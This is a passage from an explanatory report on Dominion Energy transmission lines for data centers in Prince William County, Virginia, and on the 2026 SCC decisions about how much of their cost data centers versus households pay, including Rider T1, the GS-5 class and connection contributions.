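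The rule also makes it harder to distinguish a line built for a customer from one built for reliability. Dominion can truthfully tell residents that the Hornbaker project, for example, is needed to meet reliability standards, even though residents are right if they answer that there would be no violation without the data centers.

The need for the line depends heavily on the forecast. In 2025, Dominion's own data center customers used about 41 percent of the power they had contracted for. If the three campuses used the same share of the power they requested, they would draw roughly 250 MW, below the 300 MW threshold. A forecast can therefore create a reliability need well before the demand exists. Building the line early can still be reasonable, because a utility that waited for actual demand to reach 300 MW would break the rule for years during construction.

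The overhead Hornbaker project will cost about $94.3 million, or $81.8 million with a change of route. A partly buried version would have cost $302.5 million. The extra cost, about 2.2 times the price of the overhead line, would have been within the 2018 pilot program's limit, but that program closed to new projects in 2020. The hearing examiner found no reliability, environmental or other benefit that justified the expense. No homes are within 100 feet of the center of the overhead route, and only eight are within 250 feet.

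The SCC received two public comments. Developers disputed the plans more actively because they wanted the lines to take up less of their building land. Mortenson Development, for example, asked for more freedom to build inside the right-of-way, and two other companies got the route moved on their properties, which also lowered the cost.

### Nokesville–Bristow: the county as landowner

Dominion's plan for a 230 kV line from Nokesville to Bristow has revived the Haymarket dispute. The line would run about 6.5 miles from an existing substation to a new switching station. According to Dominion Energy's *Nokesville* project page, it would keep service dependable as the Innovation Park area expands and would meet PJM's reliability standards. Knight thought Amazon should have built its campus in this business park, which was closer to strong lines in 2016. After a decade of growth, the area now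 needs new lines too.

Dominion has not published a load forecast on the project page or named the customers behind the growth, so outsiders cannot yet check the claim that the project is needed. Vida Carroll, who founded a local civic association, said at a protest outside one of Dominion's open houses that neighbors' yards were "being used as an extension cord for big data", according to Potomac Local News' *Nokesville and Bristow Residents Protest Dominion Energy Power Line Plans*. Opponents of the Haymarket line had likewise called it an extension cord for Amazon.

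On July 14, 2026, the supervisors unanimously resolved not to support two of the possible routes, 5 and 12, and said they did not intend to let Dominion use county land or easements for them. *Prince William Supervisors Shoot Down Two Proposed Lines* (Kiser, 2026) reports that the decision protects a tree preserve in Broad Run Linear Park and followed lobbying by the Braemar and Victory Lakes neighborhoods. Dominion confirmed that it had dropped at least one of the two routes.

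Nine days later, the Coalition to Protect Prince William County led a rally outside another open house, at Patriot High School in Nokesville. Local officials and state senators spoke against the line, and demonstrators carried signs reading "Bury the Lines". Dominion replied that burying the line isn't feasible because of bedrock and existing utilities, according to Kiser (2026) in *Residents Rally Against Planned 6.5-Mile Transmission Line*.

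Dominion ran into both obstacles at Haymarket and still finished the line, so "infeasible" may mean slow and very expensive. The ground could be worse on this route, and Dominion will have to support the claim with evidence when it applies. The SCC accepted such an argument in 2026, when it approved the overhead Golden–Mars line in Loudoun County after finding that the evidence did not show burial to be technically feasible, according to News From The States' *SCC approves Loudoun transmission line, nixes undergrounding*. State legislators had just passed bills for a new pilot program with four buried lines, but the SCC said the program would not apply to that case.

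The county can refuse to give up its own land for a power line, as it did at Haymarket, where Dominion treated its refusals as final in 2017. This works only on routes that cross county property. Each refusal protects the people near one route but makes the other routes more likely, including those over private land. At Haymarket the county's refusals delayed the line, but burying it took an act of the legislature, which the supervisors cannot count on again.

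As of August 2026, Dominion had not applied to the SCC for the Nokesville–Bristow line. It was still settling the route and planned to file in the fourth quarter.

The 500 kV Morrisville–Wishing Star line is a much larger project and is further along. It would run 36.5 miles through Fauquier, Prince William and Loudoun counties, mostly along or near an existing right-of-way. On its *Morrisville* project page, Dominion Energy attributes the need for the line to regional growth since 2008, including data centers, rather than to one customer. For an overhead line of this size, the SCC must favor routes whose center is more than 150 feet from homes, schools, day care centers and places of worship, unless no such route is practicable.

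| Line | Length and voltage | Main need given | Estimated cost, overhead / partly buried | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haymarket | 5.3 miles, 230 kV | One data center campus | $51 million / $167 million | In service since March 2022, partly buried, for about $230 million |
| Daves Store | Under 3 miles, 230 kV | New data center load | – | Approved October 2024 |
| Hornbaker | About 5.3 miles, 230 kV | A new data center and the 300 MW rule | $94.3 million / $302.5 million | Approved December 2025, overhead |
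| Nokesville–Bristow | 6.5 miles, 230 kV | Growth around Innovation Park | – | Application planned for late 2026 |
| Morrisville–Wishing Star | 36.5 miles, 500 kV, partly in the county | Regional growth, including data centers | – | Filed February 2026; SCC hearing scheduled for November 2026 |

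## Who causes the cost of a power line, and who pays it

The SCC decides who pays for power lines in rate cases, which are separate from the cases in which it approves the lines. Dominion has traditionally spread the cost of new transmission lines across all its customers, even when a line served a single campus.

Cost causation is the principle that customers should pay the costs they cause a utility to incur. Regulators have long relied on it. Neither side in Virginia rejects it, but the two sides disagree about what it means to cause a cost.

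One approach divides the cost of the whole grid according to use. A campus that accounts for 1 percent of the load when the grid is busiest pays 1 percent of that cost, which includes the cost of its own connection. Under the other approach, the "but for" test, regulators ask whether the utility would have built a facility without a particular customer. If not, that customer pays for all of it. For a line like Haymarket's, which cost about $230 million, a campus with 1 percent of the load would pay about $2.3 million under the first approach and the full amount under the second.

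### How Rider T1 divides the cost

Dominion's retail customers pay for transmission mainly through Rider T1, a charge that the SCC resets each year. Before the 2026 case, it was $11.79 a month for a typical residential customer (a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month), according to Virginia Scope.

The SCC divides the total among rate classes, which are groups of similar customers such as households or large businesses. Dominion finds the hour in each month when its whole system is busiest and measures each class's load in that hour. It then averages each class's twelve readings. A class's share of the cost is its average divided by the sum of all the classes' averages. Engineers call this the 12 coincident peak method, or 12CP.

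The method makes sense because utilities build the grid for its busiest hours. But it relies on past readings, so a fast-growing class like data centers pays according to its earlier, smaller size, even though Dominion is already building for its future load.

As an invented example, suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and has only two classes of customer, households and data centers. Household demand averages 8,000 MW at the monthly peaks and is not growing. Data center demand averaged 2,000 MW at the peaks last year and will average 3,000 MW this year, and data centers have contracts for 5,000 MW.

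| Data center load that the regulator counts | Households' share | Households pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 MW (last year's peaks) | 80.0% | $800 million |
| 3,000 MW (this year's peaks) | 72.7% | $727 million |
| 4,250 MW (85% of contracts) | 65.3% | $653 million |

But changing the count doesn't satisfy the "but for" test. If $200 million of the total went to lines that serve only data centers, households would still pay about $131 million of it in the last row. To remove that amount, the regulator would have to take those lines out of the pool and bill the data centers for them directly.

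### The GS-5 rate class

The Virginia State Corporation Commission (SCC) took up the problem in a November 2025 order on Dominion's rates. A Dominion study in that case compared the returns the company earned on its investment from each class of customer. In 2024, Dominion earned a 3.01 percent return on transmission from its largest customers, the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting. It earned 22.41 percent from other large businesses. The study used a different allocation method from Rider T1, as the SCC acknowledged, so these figures don't show how much data centers underpaid through that charge. Because of the figures, however, the SCC decided to examine transmission costs in Dominion's next annual case.

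The SCC also created a separate class, GS-5, for customers with a demand of at least 25 MW on one site and a load factor of at least 75 percent. The class starts on January 1, 2027. A customer that signs up from that date on must commit to 14 years, with up to four years to build up its load. If it leaves early, it owes the minimum charges for the remaining years.

Under the minimum charges, a customer pays for at least 85 percent of its contracted demand for transmission and distribution, and at least 60 percent for generation. A campus with a 300 MW contract therefore pays for at least 255 MW of transmission and 180 MW of generation once its build-up period is over. If it draws 120 MW, its transmission charge is more than twice what it would be if based on actual use.

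The campus must also post collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, or $450 million. A company with excellent credit can reduce that by up to 70 percent, to $135 million. Dominion releases a fourteenth of the collateral each year.

The transmission and distribution minimums apply to both existing and new customers in the class, but customers that Dominion served before 2016 are exempt from all three minimums. Some customers that had already arranged to buy power from a competing supplier, or had agreed to interruptions in their service, are exempt only from the generation minimum. The SCC accepted Dominion's evidence that these older customers pose different risks.

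The minimum payments mainly protect other customers from campuses that stay half empty. The Piedmont Environmental Council thought 14 years was too short, because its expert calculated that 61 percent of the capital costs of serving data centers would still be unrecovered after that time. Campuses that stay will keep paying the minimums, so that figure is the share at risk if they leave. The council was also disappointed that data centers would not have to pay for their own lines.

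Many data centers in Prince William are outside GS-5 because they buy their power from NOVEC, which recovers its transmission costs through its own rates.

### The 2026 Rider T1 case

The SCC must by law decide a Rider T1 case within three months, and most of these cases are routine. In 2026 Dominion asked to recover about $1.5 billion, and it initially estimated that this would add $2.90 a month to a typical household's bill.

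The SCC's staff, who participate in rate cases separately from the commissioners, supported the critics' main complaint. Andrew Boehnlein, a manager on the staff, testified that data centers were the biggest driver of Dominion's transmission projects and their costs, according to States Newsroom's *SCC considers making data centers shoulder more of the cost of transmission* (2026). Dominion's 2024 long-term plan had listed 203 such projects. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation* that staff attorney Andrew Major told the July 14 hearing there would be "a glaring cross-class subsidization" in favor of new large customers whichever allocation method the SCC chose. This is because, as the invented example shows, even with a better measure of peak load, all classes still share the cost of lines built for one class.

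The Piedmont Environmental Council hired Greg Abbott, a former deputy director of the SCC division where Boehnlein works, as its expert witness. The council and Abbott asked the SCC to adopt the "but for" test, which the council said Pennsylvania already used. The council's *Virginians’ Electric Bills Are on the Line* says that Dominion's 70 GW of requests would require about 233 new substations, costing $6 billion to $12 billion. That is $26 million to $52 million each, not including new lines. The total is probably too high as a forecast, but the cost per substation doesn't depend on how many Dominion builds.

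The council also asked its supporters to write to the SCC, and more than 360 people commented, far more than in the Hornbaker or Daves Store cases. Rider T1 appears on the bill of every household Dominion serves, not only those near a route. Opponents also had more to gain in the rate case, because the SCC could change who paid for lines without refusing service to anyone, so Dominion's duty to serve was not an obstacle.

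Governor Abigail Spanberger's administration also weighed in on the case, which was unusual. In May she had signed legislation directing regulators to assign electricity costs to data centers (Paullin, 2026, *Virginia governor signs Dominion-backed bills. All eyes on regulators now*). Inside Climate News' *Virginia’s Governor Weighs in on Pivotal Case About Data Center Transmission Costs* reports that she had changed a bill so that regulators must take "all steps necessary" to protect households from the costs of serving data centers. Her chief energy officer, Josephus Allmond, supported the "but for" test in testimony filed on July 9. His deputy, Louise White, told the SCC that the test should cover any network or substation upgrade that a large customer triggered. The administration also wanted data centers to be able to pay up front, and asked for a technical conference on how Dominion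 plans its grid. State Senator Russet Perry of Loudoun, whose own bill on the subject had failed in the House, testified in support of the test.

The technology companies wanted any up-front payments to be voluntary. Amazon argued that developers should be able to pay for their own infrastructure in return for a faster connection (Aton, 2026, *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*). Google supported voluntary payments under Dominion's line extension policy, which sets what new customers pay to be connected. Either arrangement would benefit companies in a hurry to connect but give those that could wait little reason to pay.

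Microsoft's lawyer argued that the SCC had not announced a review of how it assigns costs, and that three months was too short for one. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the November order, in which the SCC told Dominion to propose alternative allocations in this case. But those alternatives were ways of dividing the common pool. Microsoft's objection was stronger on charging individual customers for their connections, because the SCC had given much less notice that it might do that. Michael Barber, an analyst at the Piedmont Environmental Council, agreed that the case was very short, and told Utility Dive that the SCC had probably gone as far as it could in the time.

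Dominion was willing to shift some costs to large customers, but it joined the technology companies in arguing that the SCC should give recent changes time to work before adding more. In testimony on June 30, it cut its estimate of the monthly increase from $2.90 to $0.94 after recalculating the effect of customers returning from competing suppliers and accounting for the 85 percent minimum in GS-5.

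### What the SCC ordered on July 31

The SCC approved an allocation that reflects forecast growth in large loads and the 85 percent minimum. The typical increase became $0.94 a month from September 1. This lower figure came from Dominion's own revision a month earlier and has nothing to do with data centers paying for their connections, though Governor Spanberger called the order a real step toward lower energy costs.

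The new minimum also accounts for only part of the cut. According to Utility Dive, it lowers the residential class's allocation factor by at most 2.84 percent. If that is a percentage of the class's share, it would take about 42 cents off a monthly charge of $14.69 (the old charge plus $2.90). Dominion's other recalculations would account for most of the remaining $1.54.

The larger change concerns new connections. The SCC gave Dominion 90 days, until October 29, to propose a line extension policy that requires customers to pay up front toward the facilities that serve them, a payment called a contribution in aid of construction. The policy would apply to "direct connect" facilities, the substations and lines that join a large customer to the main transmission grid. A new or expanding customer would owe the contribution if Dominion would not have built those facilities without that customer's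 load.

The customer would not pay the whole cost, however. As TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links* explains, Dominion would first subtract the transmission charges it expects to collect from the customer:

Contribution = eligible construction cost − expected transmission revenue

If the expected revenue is higher than the cost, the contribution is zero.

The contribution depends heavily on the revenue estimate, as Hornbaker's $94.3 million overhead design illustrates. The example is hypothetical because the SCC approved that project before the new policy and its customer buys from NOVEC. It assumes that a similar campus pays $15 million a year in transmission charges, roughly what 255 MW would bring in if Dominion spread $1.5 billion evenly over its record peak load. The contribution would be $49.3 million if Dominion counted three years of revenue, $19.3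 million if it counted five, and nothing if it counted seven.

The reason for the credit is that a campus that paid for its entire connection and the full Rider T1 charge would be covering its own facilities and a share of other customers' connections. But revenue credited toward the connection can't also pay the campus's share of the older grid, so the more Dominion credits, the more of the shared grid other customers must pay for. Spanberger's statement that data centers would pay "the full cost" of the transmission they require was therefore too strong. Her office also estimated savings of hundreds of millions of dollars without publishing a calculation.

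### Shared loops, regional lines and projects already approved

The "but for" test works best when one customer needs one line, and badly when several campuses share a loop. Suppose three campuses of 110 MW each depend on the same two circuits. Together they draw 330 MW, which is above the planning rule's 300 MW threshold, so Dominion must add a third source. If any one campus were absent, the load would be 220 MW and Dominion would not need the third source. Each campus is therefore a "but for" cause of the third source's entire cost.

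If a fourth campus of the same size is added, the load rises to 440 MW. Removing any one campus still leaves 330 MW, enough to require the upgrade, so no single campus is a "but for" cause, even though the upgrade serves only these four. If Dominion instead applied the test in order of arrival, the third campus would pay the full cost.

Regulators could solve this by treating the campuses as a group and dividing the cost by megawatts. They could also assign such costs to the whole GS-5 class, which the SCC said it might consider. That would protect households, but a company that chose a site near strong lines would help pay for lines to competitors that didn't. It would also weaken the incentive to build where the grid has room, as residents in the Haymarket case had wanted Amazon to do.

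The order postpones a decision on these costs. The SCC acknowledged that its direct-connect policy might not cover every reliability upgrade that large customers cause. This matters for Prince William because Dominion doesn't attribute the Nokesville–Bristow line to a single customer. Under a narrow definition of "direct connect", all customers would still pay for most of that line. Dominion and the SCC's staff have to propose the definition, so who pays much of the cost depends on their wording.

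The costs of regional lines are even harder to assign. Valley Link, a planned 765 kV line, would run about 115 miles from Lynchburg to Culpeper and bring more power toward Northern Virginia. The commissioners cited it as an example of a project whose costs they might one day assign to GS-5, according to States Newsroom's *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026). The Piedmont Environmental Council wants the data center industry to pay the line's full cost.

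Data centers are probably the main reason for building Valley Link now, but it will also carry power for other customers for decades. That makes a good case for charging GS-5 a larger share of the cost than its share of peak load, but a weaker case for charging it the full cost. The SCC can't change the federal rules that determine how much of a regional line Dominion's customers owe. Aton reports that PJM says its plans to protect the public depend on state action.

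The order doesn't apply to lines that the SCC has already approved. The Piedmont Environmental Council's *State Corporation Commission Says Virginians Should Not Pay for Data Center Transmission* (2026) lists Daves Store in Prince William and the Germanna line in Culpeper among the projects that all customers will keep paying for. Before the SCC ruled on Germanna, a $54 million project, the council complained in its 2024 comments that neither Dominion's application nor the staff's report explained who would pay. Households will therefore keep paying for much of what Dominion has built for data centers in the county, though there is a case for exempting the approved lines, since the customers signed up under the old rules.

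### The industry's reply

The Data Center Coalition, which did not take part in the case, accepted the SCC's authority to divide the costs. Its director of Virginia government affairs, Nicole Riley, said the order would continue a trend in which data centers pay a larger share of transmission costs and residents pay a smaller one.

Households can pay a smaller share of the grid's cost and still owe more if the total cost rises. For example, households that pay 80 percent of a $1 billion grid owe $800 million. If their share drops to 70 percent while the cost rises to $1.3 billion, they owe $910 million. In the 2026 case, the residential class's allocation factor fell, but the typical monthly charge rose from $11.79 to about $12.73.

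The industry is right that a new customer can lower other people's bills by taking on part of the cost of the existing grid. In the invented example, households would save money if the total cost stayed at $1,000 million. But households' declining share of the cost doesn't show whether they gain or lose, because that depends on whether data centers pay more in transmission charges than they add to the cost of the grid.

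The companies' request for time is reasonable for GS-5, which has not started yet, so nobody has seen how it affects bills. Waiting would still not have dealt with the cost of connections. A minimum charge makes a campus pay for capacity it reserved and doesn't use, but the cost of the campus's substation stays in the common pool.

### Appeals and the next case

Microsoft took steps in September to preserve its right to challenge the order and had until November to file a formal appeal, according to DiGangi's *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision* (2026). It is unclear whether Microsoft appealed, or how Dominion defined "direct connect" in its October filing.

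The SCC will review Dominion's policy in a new case, which may also cover the costs of shared and regional lines. In August there was no clear date for a ruling. The subject has also come up in the SCC's hearings on Dominion's proposed merger with NextEra, a Florida energy company. Joe Reid, a lawyer for both companies, told the commissioners in November that the merger case was "simply not the one to litigate" whether data centers pay their fair share (DiGangi, 2026, *NextEra-Dominion merger hearings kick off with focus on scope*).
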